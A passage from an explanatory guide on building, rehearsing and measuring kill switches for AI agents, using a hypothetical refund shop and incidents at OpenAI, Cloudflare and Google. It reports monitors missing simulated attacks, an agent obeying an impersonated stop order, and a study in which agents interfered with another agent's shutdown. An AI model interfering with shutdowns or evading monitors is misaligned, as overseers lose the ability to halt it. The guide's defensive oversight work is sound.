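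Control Room cuts off the model's output, while MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch cuts off access to other systems. Stopping only the output would let the refund shop's program keep paying refunds already requested, and blocking only the payment credential would let the agent keep promising refunds to customers in writing. The shop should do both, blocking the credential first because payments are harder to undo.

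### Who may stop the agent, and when

A trigger is any event that prompts a stop, such as an alert from a monitor, reaching a spending limit, a run of complaints, or a call from the bank. For each trigger, the shop has to decide in advance who may act on it and how much they may stop.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a 30-minute rule for OpenAI's research teams that makes pausing the default. Under the rule, when monitors find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They must pause the activity unless they can show that the alarm is false, so a team that can't work out what is happening has to pause.

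OpenAI also aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system first surfaces the activity, so an hour could pass before a pause even if everyone met both targets. In that hour, the refund agent would pay out $12,000 in wrongful refunds. A time limit that is reasonable for a research laboratory may be too long for a product that handles money.

The rule also depends on people carrying it out. In the September incident, the run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert. Origo's *Aggasztó dolgot művelt az OpenAI mesterséges intelligenciája, inkább leállították* (2026) reports that staff had expected the system to stop the run automatically, that it did not, and that it was unclear whether they should stop it by hand. OpenAI had published the 30-minute rule a month earlier, so either the alert did not qualify for it or staff did not follow it. The shop could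 avoid this confusion by putting the deadline into the software. Ten minutes after an alert, the refund tool would switch itself off unless the person on duty had cancelled the countdown and given a reason.

Sometimes a monitor should act at once, without waiting for anyone. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *H* the harm the agent would do while a person decides, and *C* the cost of stopping it for that time. An immediate stop is worth its cost when

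*p* × *H* > *C*

Suppose a person takes 30 minutes to decide. At five wrongful refunds a minute and $40 each, *H* is $6,000. Disabling the refund tool for that time sends customers to a slower queue, which the shop estimates will cost it $200. The monitor should then disable the tool whenever *p*, the chance of a real fault, is above about 3%. Shutting down the whole agent would cost $3,000 in lost sales and unanswered questions, so *p* would have to exceed 50%. A monitor can therefore disable a single tool on weak evidence and leave a full shutdown to a person. The shop has to estimate *p* from past alerts, so it will have to guess at first if the monitor is new.

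At OpenAI, a monitor can already send a stop order to Control Room if a problem is serious enough. Alex Goryachev (2026) objects that OpenAI's plan for fully autonomous shutdown leaves a private company deciding when its own system is shut down.

Monitors can't be the only trigger, because they miss things. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. Half of the attacks went undetected all ten times, and only eight were caught every time. METR, which evaluates AI models, then spent three weeks attacking the system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since patched. The simulated attacks were specially designed, so the results don't give a detection rate for ordinary faults. But they show why people also need the authority to stop an agent when the monitoring has raised no alert.

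The shop might divide that authority as follows. The payment system automatically refuses any refund above $200. A monitor may pause a session, slow the agent down or disable the refund tool. Any employee on duty may stop the whole agent, and the shop promises not to punish anyone for doing so in good faith. Only a manager may suspend a customer's account, because that means accusing a particular person and is less urgent once the refund tool is off. The credentials of this agent and the shop's other agents, including those that write its software, must not let them change any of these settings.

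### A safe state for the refund agent

The shop can cut off a faulty agent's access to money immediately without leaving refunds half finished. When the kill switch is triggered, the shop revokes the agent's credential. A separate program, which contains no AI model, then deals with the unfinished refunds. Its credential lets it look up, hold, cancel and record refunds but not create them.

| Where the refund stands when the stop comes | What the separate program does |
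|---|---|
| The agent has promised it but not requested it | Sends the conversation to staff, who decide whether to honour the promise |
| It is waiting out the one-hour hold | Extends the hold until a person approves or cancels the refund |
| The shop has sent it and the bank has not replied | Looks it up at the bank by its reference number, without sending it again |
| The bank has paid, but the order record is out of date | Updates the record, so that nobody pays the customer twice |
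| It is complete | Lists it for review if it dates from after the fault began |

A refund is most likely to be paid twice when the bank hasn't replied. The bank may never have received the request, or it may have paid and the confirmation got lost. Staff who assume the refund wasn't paid will send it again. The shop should give every refund a unique reference number before sending it, so that staff can ask the bank about that payment.

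**Queued jobs.** The program that sends payments should check for a stop just before it sends each one. If it checks only when a payment joins the queue, everything already there will go out. On that Saturday, checking before each send would have stopped the last ten minutes of payments and saved $2,000. The one-hour hold would have cut the shop's loss from $16,200 to $2,200, because the stop took effect 71 minutes after the trouble began and only refunds from the first 11 minutes would have gone out. However, every honest customer would have had to wait an extra hour.

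A queue can also cause trouble when the stop ends. If the shop releases the queue after two days, hundreds of old refunds may go out at once, including some that staff have already paid by hand. It is safer to cancel the queued refunds and build a new list from the current order records.

**Records.** Before anyone repairs the agent or restores an earlier version, the shop should save what it will need to find the cause: the conversations, the agent's written instructions and stored notes, the model version, every tool request with its result, and the payment reference numbers. To be able to calculate the stop time, it should also record when the harm began, when the alert came, who decided to stop and when, when the stop took effect, and when the last payment left. The shop should keep the copies where the agent can't change or delete them, and let only investigators read them, because they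 contain customers' complaints and payment details.

**Notice.** The shop should tell a customer in the middle of a conversation that the agent is off, where their refund stands and when a person will reply. It should also ask them not to submit the request again, so that the staff's queue doesn't fill with duplicates. The message needn't explain the fault, because that might teach more people the trick. The shop should also tell its own staff, the bank and the model's supplier, which may be able to check whether its other customers have the same problem.

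### Conditions for restarting

The shop should write down its conditions for restarting the agent before it uses the kill switch. Once the agent is off, each hour costs money, so the first plausible repair will look good enough.

After the September incident, for example, OpenAI said it would resume its paused research only when it was satisfied that it had closed the gap and new tests had found nothing similar. It did not plan to restart the affected training run. According to Origo, a new run with further safety changes would replace it. The Insider reports that training resumed on October 1 with the models' internet access cut off.

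A stop that covers everything can be lifted in stages, as OpenAI had also done after the Hugging Face break-in. It first restored a more limited and secure way for models to run code, then examined each research workload separately. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed further changes. The company prioritized moving safety and alignment research into the more secure environments.

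A restart also needs new tests, because the old ones missed the fault. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that existing tests had not caught. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI turned those failures into new tests, began monitoring the model's whole sequence of actions, and gave users more visibility and control.

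For the refund agent, the conditions might be:

- The team can reproduce the double refund in the copy of the shop's systems, and the repaired agent no longer pays twice when testers vary the trick.
- Every refund from the incident is complete, cancelled or assigned to a named person.
- The agent has a new credential, and the old one no longer works anywhere.
- The kill switch works on the repaired version.

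One person can stop the agent, but restarting it should take both an engineer who did not write the repair and the manager responsible for the losses. If the team can't find the cause, they can bring the agent back without the refund tool, so it answers questions and passes every refund request to staff. If they do find the cause, the agent restarts with 2% of customers and a lower payment limit.

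## How a kill switch can fail or cause harm

The repaired refund agent returns to service with a kill switch that passed its test that day. Six months later the switch may no longer work, because a password has expired or because somebody has given the agent a tool that the switch doesn't cover. Nobody will notice until the next test or the next emergency. The switch might also stop an agent that is working properly, because a monitor wrongly flagged heavy traffic as an attack.

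The shop has to guard against both failure on demand and false trips, but measures against one often make the other more likely. A more sensitive monitor catches more faults and raises more false alarms. Requiring a second person's approval prevents rash stops, but it also prevents a necessary one if that person is asleep. False trips can be dangerous as well as expensive. Ye, writing about safety systems in chemical plants, points out that people make mistakes while they reset and restart equipment, and a mistake during a restart at the shop could mean paying someone twice.

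### The arithmetic of hidden failures

Engineers who design emergency shutdowns for industrial plants estimate the chance that a shutdown will fail when needed from two numbers: *r*, the rate at which hidden failures arise (those nobody notices while the plant runs normally), and *T*, the time between tests. *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, shows that a hidden failure arises on average halfway between two tests, and so disables the shutdown for half the interval.

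chance of failure on demand ≈ *r* × *T* / 2

Suppose the shop's stop develops one hidden failure in ten years.

Yearly tests: 0.1 × 1 / 2 = 5%

Monthly tests: 0.1 × (1/12) / 2 ≈ 0.4%

These are averages. *Calculation of system reliability metrics*, a chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, notes that the chance of failure changes between tests. With yearly tests, it is close to zero just after a test and nearly 10% just before the next one.

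A second stop can reduce the risk. For example, the payment provider could revoke the agent's credential, and the shop's own program could refuse to send the agent's payments. Either would keep the money from leaving. If the two stops fail independently, the chance that both have failed at time *t* after a test is about (*rt*)², which averages *r*²*T*²/3 over the interval. With yearly tests, that is 0.3%, slightly more than 5% of 5% (0.25%), because both stops are most likely to have failed just before the annual test.

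Real stops are rarely independent. Suppose a tenth of failures disable both, perhaps because staff reach both through the same login service. The formulas in *Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (Groot, 2025) then add a tenth of 5%, or 0.5%, which raises the total risk to about 0.8%. Shared faults now account for most of it. Testing the two stops six months apart would nearly halve the total, provided that staff who found a fault in one also checked the other.

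It is hard to know how many faults are shared. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) uses operating experience to estimate the proportion for equipment in the petroleum industry. The shop has no comparable operating record for its software and would have to guess.

Having two stops also causes more false trips, because either can stop the agent by mistake. If each trips falsely once every two years, the pair will cause about one false trip a year. Requiring both to trip before the agent stops would almost eliminate false trips, but then the agent would keep running if either failed.

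Two-out-of-three voting is a compromise in which three separate channels monitor the agent, and the agent stops when any two signal a stop. One broken channel can't stop the agent on its own, or keep it running when the other two signal a stop. The table assumes yearly tests, one hidden failure per channel every ten years, and one false trip per channel every two years.

| Arrangement | Failure on demand, no shared faults | Failure on demand, a tenth of faults shared | False trips |
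|---|---|---|---|
| One stop | 5% | 5% | One in two years |
| Two stops, either is enough | 0.3% | 0.8% | About one a year |
| Two stops, both must agree | 10% | About 10% | Rare |
| Three channels, any two must agree | 1% | 1.3% to 2% | Rare |

The last row gives a range because there are two versions of the formula. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) sets out the international standard's version, which gives 1.3%. Groot's version gives 2%, because a shared fault can disable more combinations of channels when there are three.

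Voting among redundant controllers does not rule out false trips. Reliabilityweb's *Why a Single Safety Controller Failure Triggered a Gas Turbine Trip* describes a turbine that shut down after only one of its three safety controllers failed. Such a system can outvote a broken controller only while the controllers stay synchronised and communicate reliably. Otherwise, it shuts the machine down by design.

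The best arrangement depends on what each error costs. Suppose the shop needs its kill switch once a year. If the switch fails when needed, the shop loses $16,200, as much as the whole Saturday incident cost. A false trip costs $3,000.

- One stop with yearly tests costs $810 a year in failures and $1,500 in false trips, or $2,310.
- Two stops with yearly tests, either sufficient, cost $135 and $3,000, or $3,135.
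- One stop with monthly tests costs about $70 and $1,500, or $1,570.

For this shop, testing its existing stop more often is better than adding a second one. But if a failed stop cost $1 million, two stops with monthly tests would be cheapest, at about $3,400 a year compared with $5,700 for one. These figures exclude the cost of the tests and the second stop.

### Why software fits the formula loosely

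The formula was made for valves and relays, which work until they wear out or jam. Parts of a software kill switch fail in a similar way, and regular tests find these failures. For example, credentials expire, employees change their phone numbers, or the payment provider alters the interface the switch uses.

A programming fault is different because it is in the code from the start. It causes the same failure whenever the right conditions occur, and an annual test that never creates those conditions will never find it. A second copy of the program contains the same fault, so the two copies would share nearly all such failures, rather than a tenth of them. The shop would gain much from a second stop only if it worked by a different method.

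The shop also doesn't know *r*. Even after twelve successful monthly tests, the stop could still fail up to 22% of the time, at 95% confidence, so the 0.4% above is only as accurate as the guess used to calculate it. The formula is still useful for comparing designs. The shop should also test the stop after every change to the agent, because a change can break it even the day after a successful test.

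### A kill switch that caused an outage

On December 5, 2025, Cloudflare caused an outage by using a kill switch, even though it followed its own procedure. Less than three weeks earlier, it had promised more kill switches in response to another outage.

Cloudflare (2025) explains that its engineers were enlarging a memory buffer so its firewall could protect customers against a newly disclosed vulnerability. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger buffer. The engineers turned the tool off because nobody needed it at the time and it had no effect on customers' traffic.

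The kill switch worked by skipping a rule in the firewall. Cloudflare had used it successfully in several earlier incidents, but never on an "execute" rule, which starts another set of rules. The software skipped the rule correctly, but later code looked for the rule's results, found none and returned an error. The bug had been in the code for many years. It affected only customers who were on Cloudflare's older software and used its managed firewall rules, but they accounted for about 28% of the web traffic the company served.

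The change reached the whole network by 08:48 UTC, a minute after the engineers made it. Cloudflare declared an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and service was back a minute later. The change and its reversal each took about a minute to take effect, so engineers spent most of the 25 minutes working out what to reverse.

A gradual rollout would probably have revealed the error on a few servers first, and Cloudflare's engineers had time for one because the tool they were turning off was harmless. In a real emergency, a kill switch that takes an hour to reach every server is too slow. A company can keep two routes for the same order, a gradual one for routine changes and an immediate one for when harm is under way. Cloudflare has since moved most of its configuration changes to gradual rollouts.

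Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still strongly favours kill switches, arguing that systems will always behave unexpectedly and that operators need ways to change them while they run. Cloudflare's earlier successes support that view. The narrower lesson for the shop is that it should test its switch on every kind of task the agent performs, including a refund that is waiting for the bank's reply.

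### An off switch that took 40 minutes

On June 12, 2025, a new check on customers' usage limits disrupted much of Google Cloud. Google had built an off switch, which it called a red button, into the check. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's incident report. Google had released the check region by region two weeks earlier, but no policy at the time triggered the faulty code. On June 12 a policy update with blank fields reached every region within seconds, and the software crashed everywhere.

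Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. The red button was not ready to roll out until about 25 minutes after the start, and the rollout finished within 40 minutes of the start. Customers therefore waited about half an hour after the diagnosis for the rollout to finish, a delay that a company would miss if it recorded only whether a switch exists.

Turning the feature off did not restore service everywhere. In some of the larger regions, programs restarted all at once and overloaded a database they depended on. The us-central1 region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover. Google lacked a common safeguard that makes each program wait a random, increasing time before each retry. The shop could cause a similar surge by telling every waiting customer at once that the agent is back, so it should invite them in batches.

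### An attack on the safety system

The Cloudflare and Google incidents were accidents, but in 2017 attackers deliberately tried to disable the emergency shutdown of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), they broke into the plant's office network, moved into its industrial network and then reached the safety controllers, which shut the plant down when conditions become dangerous. The malware, Triton, gave the attackers complete remote control of these controllers.

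The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment that no court has tested. It alleges that the attackers designed Triton so that the plant could run unsafely while appearing normal. But they made mistakes, and the malware caused a fault that led the safety system to shut the plant down automatically, twice. The FBI reports that investigators looking into a shutdown found the malware before the attackers could use it fully. The US government attributes Triton to a Russian state research institute.

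Two false trips may therefore have prevented a disaster. An operator who dismissed them as a nuisance and reset the controllers would have left the attackers in place. The shop should investigate a false trip as carefully as a real one, because tampering with a switch can trip it.

The FBI advises industrial plants to keep safety systems on an isolated network, send data out of them over a one-way link, and show an alarm whenever somebody sets a controller to accept new programming. This advice applies fairly well to software. The shop could let the agent's monitors read the state of the kill switch but not change it, and alert two managers whenever anyone edits the switch's code.

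### Protecting the stop without slowing it down

Each safeguard against misuse adds something the person on duty must get through to use the kill switch. During Cloudflare's November and December 2025 outages, its own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed to make repairs, according to *Code Orange* (2025), the company's recovery plan. Some internal systems had also gone down with the network. In November, customers who were not already logged in could not reach their settings, because the login page used Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, which had failed.

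If an agent and its kill switch share a cloud account, a billing dispute or a stolen password could disable both. The remedy is to run the kill switch on separate infrastructure with its own logins. But a separate system costs money, and it becomes unreliable because nobody uses it day to day. Staff forget the password, or an update to the main system breaks the connection.

A second route to the kill switch makes staff less likely to be locked out of it. In a later post, also titled *Code Orange*, Cloudflare reports that it built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services. Previously, only a handful of people could use its emergency access, which gave them few tools. A backup route also gives attackers another way in, and they look for the weaker one. The shop's second route should let staff stop the agent but not restart it or change its limits, so that someone who stole that login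 could cause a false trip but not send money.

Authentication, checking who is giving the order, has to happen outside the agent. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) describes an agent that obeyed a stop order from someone impersonating its owner. An agent that reads messages from strangers can't reliably tell who sent them. The shop should have a separate service check the employee's login before revoking the agent's credential. If a customer types "this is the manager, shut down now", the agent should keep handling their refund request.

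Fraudsters could also trip the monitors deliberately to disable the refund tool. The shop lets a monitor disable it on only a 3% chance of a real fault, so they could send suspicious requests until the monitor tripped, and do it again on the busiest day of the year. Raising the threshold would make this harder but would let more real faults through. A better design would first suspend the suspicious sessions and disable the tool for everybody only if wrongful refunds continued elsewhere.

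### Two people for a wide stop

Requiring two people to approve a stop prevents one angry or mistaken employee from shutting everything down. It also slows every necessary stop, so it makes sense only where an unnecessary stop would do a lot of harm. One employee can stop the shop's own refund agent. If the shop sold that agent to 300 other retailers, one employee should still be able to stop it for a single retailer, but stopping it for all 300 should require two.

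A kill switch can fail because the people who must approve its use can't be reached. Suppose each authorised person has a 60% chance of answering the phone within five minutes at a weekend, independently of the others. The chance of reaching two named people is then 36%, compared with 91% for reaching at least two of five. The larger group makes it more likely that two people will collude or that an attacker will steal two logins, but that risk is usually acceptable for a stop that can be undone the following day.

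One person should be able to act before the second approval arrives. While looking for a colleague, they can disable the refund tool for the retailers that have reported losses. The wide stop is then needed only for faults that nobody has found yet.

### When the control service itself breaks

OpenAI's Control Room fails closed, which suits research that can wait. For a product with customers, whether each function should fail closed depends on how much harm an outage would cause and how much harm could result from running without a working kill switch.

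The shop's 3% threshold for acting on an alert also applies to the refund tool during an outage of the control service. On cost alone, failing closed is worthwhile if the chance that the agent is faulty during the outage is above 3%. That chance is much lower on an ordinary day, but it may be higher during an outage because the same fault may have affected the agent, or an attacker may have disabled the service to keep the agent running. The losses might also continue for many hours, because the usual stop would not work. Payments should therefore fail closed, as long as staff can take over the urgent ones.

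Cloudflare and Google drew the opposite conclusion for some of their systems. When Cloudflare's bot detection cannot read a new configuration, it now uses the last one that worked. If that is missing too, it lets the traffic through, because a few more bots do less harm than taking a customer's website offline. Google decided that its usage-limit check should also let requests through when it fails.

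One hospital product might need both designs. If an AI tool warns pharmacists about dangerous drug combinations, losing the warnings could injure somebody, so the warnings should probably stay on. If the tool can also change a dose, that function should stop.

Following the last instruction received is a reasonable compromise for short interruptions. The shop could let the refund tool keep working for ten minutes after it loses contact with the control service, so a brief network fault doesn't stop it. But a stop order sent during those ten minutes may not reach the tool, which would cost $2,000 at the Saturday rate.

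### Finding dependencies before they matter

Cloudflare's engineers knew about their login page and their bot test, but nobody dealt with the connection between them in time. Hazard analysis is a systematic search for such connections. Some older methods start with the failure of a part and trace its consequences. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) argues that these methods miss accidents in which every part works as designed but the combination is dangerous.

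One of the alternatives used in the paper is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, then the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. For each hazard, they write one constraint on what must not happen and another on what to do if it happens anyway. For example, one hazard is that the safeguards don't match what the AI model can do. The corresponding constraint requires safeguards to match or exceed the model's capabilities and autonomy at all times.

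For the shop's kill switch, that constraint means the switch must cover every tool the agent can use. The fallback constraint is that any new tool the switch doesn't cover stays off until somebody has extended the switch and tested it. A developer who gave the agent permission to cancel subscriptions would then have to extend and test the switch before the tool worked.

The analysts next draw a diagram showing who controls what and how each controller learns whether an order has worked. For each order, they consider four ways it could be unsafe. The results for the shop's stop order might look like this.

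| What goes wrong | How it could happen | The dependency behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives the order | The manager waits for proof of losses | The accounts update only overnight |
| The order itself does harm | Staff pay a refund that has already gone through | Only the agent updates the order records |
| The order takes effect too late | The payment provider delays the shop's cancellations | A runaway agent has used up the number of requests the shop may make |
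| The stop ends too soon | The agent is running again at 3 a.m. | A nightly update resets every setting to "on" |

The stop button works in all four of these cases. A drill on a quiet morning might still miss the problems, because the accounts would show no losses, the agent would not have used up its requests, and staff would switch it back on before the nightly update.

A kill switch can also fail by working too late. Carlucci and colleagues count it as a loss of control when people can't halt an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They warn, too, that ordinary habits can gradually weaken safeguards. For example, staff at the shop who have dismissed fifty false alerts will look less closely at the next one.

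The paper applies these methods to a generic AI company, reconstructed from public documents, whose own staff use a coding agent. Those documents name nobody with the authority to pause, restrict or reroute the agent. They describe a controller that can widen its deployment but none that can narrow it. As the paper acknowledges, the companies may well have such people internally, and different analysts would produce different lists of hazards. Still, the shop can check for the same gap in a minute by asking who may give the agent a new tool and who may take one away. If only the first question has an answer, stopping the agent depends on somebody taking charge during an emergency.

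### Customers who lose a model

A kill switch can work as intended and still harm people who had no part in the decision to use it. When a supplier withdraws a model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, every business that relies on the model loses it at once. Ventrata faced the same problem during the Google outage and warned that some of its online orders and payments might not be going through.

In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that a kill switch triggered too aggressively could cause economic harm. Darren Guccione, the head of Keeper Security, thinks smaller companies are more exposed because they are likely to depend on the same few models and have less money to spread across several. Both men's companies sell security products, but the risk they describe does not depend on the AI Kill Switch Act becoming law, since a bankruptcy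 or an ordinary technical fault would also cut a company off from a model it relies on.

Preparation starts with a list of every process that uses a model, the supplier behind it, and the data and systems connected to it. The list should include indirect uses. For example, if the shop's translation service runs on the same model as its refund agent, shutting off that model will stop both.

Gartner's *First Take* (2026) advises large companies not to write one supplier's interface directly into their agents. It recommends putting a layer of the company's own software between the agents and the model, so that staff can switch to another supplier or to a model on the company's own servers. The company would have to put the second model through its release gate in advance and test it again after each change to the agents. The layer can also break, and the agents would then lose access to every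 model.

Automatic switching to a backup model can also undo a kill switch. Suppose the fault lies in the shop's written instructions, and the supplier suspends the shop's account to stop the wrongful refunds. If the shop's software treats the suspension as an outage, it will pass the same instructions to the backup model, which may keep issuing wrongful refunds. Before switching, the software must check why the service stopped, and leave the agent off if the supplier or the shop ordered the stop or if the reason is unclear.

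Each fallback covers different losses:

- **A second supplier** helps if the first withdraws its model, but not if both run on the same cloud service and that fails.
- **A model on the shop's own servers** keeps working whatever the suppliers do. It may be less capable, and the shop has to maintain the computers and do all the monitoring itself.
- **A simple program without AI** can accept refund requests through a form and tell customers where their refund stands. It can't judge an unusual complaint.
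- **People** can handle nearly everything, but slowly.

Perez argues for treating failure as normal in systems as complex as AI agents, and proposes fallbacks that do not depend on AI. For the shop, that means working out how much its staff could do without the agent. At full release, the agent has 10,000 conversations a day. Suppose 1,000 of them concern refunds, and one person can settle 80 refunds a day. The shop would need 13 people for the refunds alone. With ten, it would fall behind by 200 refunds a day, and after three weeks 4,200 customers would be waiting.

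The shop could hire three more people, arrange temporary help, or let the simple program settle small refunds under fixed rules. It could also decide in advance which customers go first, such as those whose refunds are large or overdue. It should put some real refunds through the fallback every month, because employees who have not handled a refund for a year will have forgotten how.

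## Rehearsing a shutdown and measuring it

Staff can forget how to stop the agent as easily as they forget how to do its work, and they may never have agreed who should stop it. In OpenAI's September incident, the run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert. According to CIOL, OpenAI blamed the delay on confusion over whether the monitoring system should have ended the run. An hour-long meeting beforehand might have exposed that confusion if someone had asked who would stop a run when the monitoring system didn't.

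Under the NIST framework, as Barrett and colleagues reproduce it, responsibilities for deactivating an AI system should be "assigned and understood". A company has to hold a rehearsal to find out whether people understand their responsibilities, because a written procedure shows only that the company has assigned them.

### A ladder of tests

Rehearsals range from a tabletop discussion to an unannounced stop of the real product. The shop should start with the simpler ones, which can reveal problems such as an expired password without stopping the product.

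| Test | What the shop does | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion exercise | Staff talk through the Saturday incident, and each person explains what they would do | Whether the controls work, and how long people would take |
| Component test | Software revokes a spare credential and checks that the payment system refuses it | Whether the parts work together, and whether anyone would use them |
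| Full stop in a copy | Staff stop the whole agent in a copy of the shop's systems, with no real money | Whether the real bank, supplier and logins behave like the copies |
| Live stop of a small share | Staff stop the agent for 5% of customers at an agreed time | Whether the stop copes with all the traffic, and whether staff would notice a fault unprompted |
| Unannounced drill | The organiser plants a fault without telling the person on duty | Whether staff could manage without their usual tools and colleagues |
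| Drill with something missing | The organiser also takes away the dashboard, or tells the manager not to answer the phone | Problems that nobody thought to rehearse |
| Restart | Staff bring the agent back under the written conditions | Whether they would keep to the conditions while a real shutdown was costing money |

The copy should include any other agents that can communicate with the one under test. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* describes a September 2026 experiment on 17 AI models, in which researchers looked for agents that interfered with another agent's shutdown. They found interference in 38.3% of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% of control runs. The settings were artificial, so these rates don't predict what would happen at the shop. But if the shop's stock-ordering agent can change the refund agent's settings, testing the refund agent alone could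 not show whether the stock-ordering agent would interfere with its shutdown.

### One complete drill

The shop's release gate requires staff to shut the agent down within fifteen minutes in a drill. The following drill tests this without warning on a Tuesday afternoon. The shutdown time is the time between the first faulty refund and the last.

A week earlier, the organiser moves 5% of conversations to a second instance of the agent with its own credential, so that staff can stop that share and leave the rest running. At 10,000 conversations a day, that share is about 20 real customers an hour. The organiser also creates test customers, whose refunds go to the shop's own payment cards.

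The drill starts only if all of these preconditions hold:

- The kill switch passed its component tests that morning.
- Two people are free to take over customers' conversations.
- The bank and the model's supplier know about the drill, so they won't mistake it for fraud.
- No real incident is open and no sale is running.
- An observer can see payments arriving on the test cards.

Anyone involved can abort the drill, and must do so if a real customer receives a wrongful payment, five customers have each waited more than ten minutes, the observer loses sight of the test cards, or a real incident begins. The organiser then removes the planted fault and revokes the second instance's credential directly at the payment provider, a route that doesn't depend on the switch under test. Staff use the agreed phrase "this is real" for anything that isn't part of the drill.

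At 14:00 the test customers begin asking for refunds, two a minute, and a planted fault makes the agent pay each one twice. The fault affects only their order numbers, and each order is worth $5. These orders skip the one-hour hold, because otherwise no money would move during the drill. The organiser also leaves one extra test refund in each unfinished state: promised, on hold, sent without a reply from the bank, and paid without an updated record, so the observer can check that the stop leaves every refund in a safe state.

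The test customers keep asking for refunds after the shutdown. If they stopped asking, the payments would end even if the switch had failed.

The organiser, the observer, the manager responsible for losses and the head of customer support know when the drill will happen. The person on duty knows only that there will be one that quarter. Customers whose conversations stop receive the usual notice and are transferred to a member of staff.

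Suppose the drill produces these times.

| Time | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The first duplicate refund leaves | Payment system |
| 14:06 | The monitor raises an alert | Monitor's log |
| 14:13 | The person on duty orders the stop | Kill switch's log |
| 14:14 | The payment system refuses the agent's credential | Payment system |
| 14:18 | The last duplicate refund leaves | Test cards' statements |
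| 15:10 | The agent restarts | Kill switch's log |
| 15:40 | Staff clear the backlog | Support queue |

The stop took 18 minutes, so the shop failed. It would have recorded a pass if it had measured only until 14:13, when the person on duty gave the order, or 14:14, when the credential stopped working. The last three refunds went through a separate queue that a developer had added for foreign orders. That queue had its own credential and didn't check for a stop.

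The observer found those payments on the test cards' statements, but the agent's own dashboard would have shown no activity after 14:14. The check therefore has to measure the activity itself. Similarly, an official who checked only a data centre's grid connection could wrongly conclude that its computers were off. Colgan and colleagues mention two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost that connection. At the shop, the observer checks the cards again the next morning, after the night's scheduled tasks and updates have run.

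Before restarting the agent, staff remove the planted fault, issue a new credential and check every test refund. The engineer and manager who approve restarts after real incidents then approve this one. Because the drill exposed a gap in the kill switch, staff handle refunds for foreign orders until the second queue also checks for a stop.

The review takes place within a week. Before seeing the logs, each participant writes down what they knew and believed at each point, because people find it hard to remember their uncertainty once they know the answer. The review might find that the person on duty spent five of the seven minutes before the stop order trying to reach a manager, although they had the authority to act alone. Every finding gets an owner and a deadline, and the shop repeats the drill with the same fault after the repairs.

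### What to measure

| Measure | Definition | Result in this drill |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | First harmful action to alert | 6 minutes |
| Time to decide | Alert to stop order | 7 minutes |
| Time to execute | Stop order to the control taking effect | 1 minute |
| Time to finish | Control taking effect to the last harmful effect | 4 minutes |
| Share of activity halted by the deadline | Tasks under way at the stop order that had ended by the deadline | 17 of 20, or 85% |
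| Actions after the stop order | Harmful actions between the order and the last effect | 5 |
| False trips | Stops when there was no fault | None |
| Time to restore | Stop order to normal service with no backlog | 87 minutes |

When the shutdown order came, the second instance had 12 conversations, seven queued payments and one scheduled task under way. Two of the payments went out in the minute before the credential stopped working, the shop cancelled two, and three were still waiting in the foreign queue at the 14:15 deadline. By then 85% of the 20 items were no longer running, but the three that remained were all payments. The shop should therefore report this percentage separately for conversations, payments and scheduled tasks.

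Drills should also test for false trips, in which a monitor or a person stops the agent when nothing is wrong. If every drill contains a fault, staff learn that stopping the agent is always right, and they get faster without getting better at recognising faults. On some days the organiser should create a harmless disturbance, such as a rush of honest returns, and record whether anyone or any monitor stops the agent. The shop should also count false trips in ordinary service, which is more likely than a drill to reveal an oversensitive monitor.

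Measuring each part of stop time separately shows where an improvement would help most. Suppose a company runs a thousand agents that each act once every ten seconds, for a total of 100 actions a second.

Actions in 35 seconds, the maximum time to execute in OpenAI's Control Room: 100 × 35 = 3,500

Actions in 30 minutes, the time OpenAI gives staff to rule out a false alarm: 100 × 1,800 = 180,000

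Executing the shutdown instantly would prevent 3,500 actions, while deciding one minute sooner would prevent 6,000, so cutting decision time matters more here. If the company took as long to respond to an alert as OpenAI did in September, the agents would take 900,000 actions.

The priority changes if a monitor can trigger the stop automatically. The 35 seconds may then become a large part of the delay after an alert, because the decision takes almost no time. The number of actions is also only a rough guide to harm. An agent that deletes a customer database does most of its damage in one action, so stopping it faster would not help much.

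### How many drills are enough

A few successful drills say little about how reliable a kill switch is. By the same reasoning as for release tests, *n* independent drills without a failure support, at 95% confidence, a reliability *R* of at least:

*R* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Successful drills, with no failures | Reliability supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
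| 299 | 99% |

After ten successful drills in a row, the switch could still fail one time in four. To support a claim of 95% reliability, the shop would need 59 drills without a failure, or 93 if one of them fails. At one drill a month, 59 drills would take almost five years, and by then the shop would have replaced most of the agent.

The same calculation applies to speed. If the slowest of ten drills took 12 minutes, the shop can be 95% confident only that at least 74% of stops would take 12 minutes or less. It should therefore be careful about promising a maximum stop time based on a few drills, and the average time would be even less informative.

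The problem is more manageable if the shop tests each part separately. Software can revoke a spare credential every night and check the result, so the shop could collect 59 successes for that component in two months. People can't rehearse every night, so the evidence about them will remain weaker. The shop can compensate by depending on them less, for example by using the countdown that disables the refund tool unless somebody cancels it.

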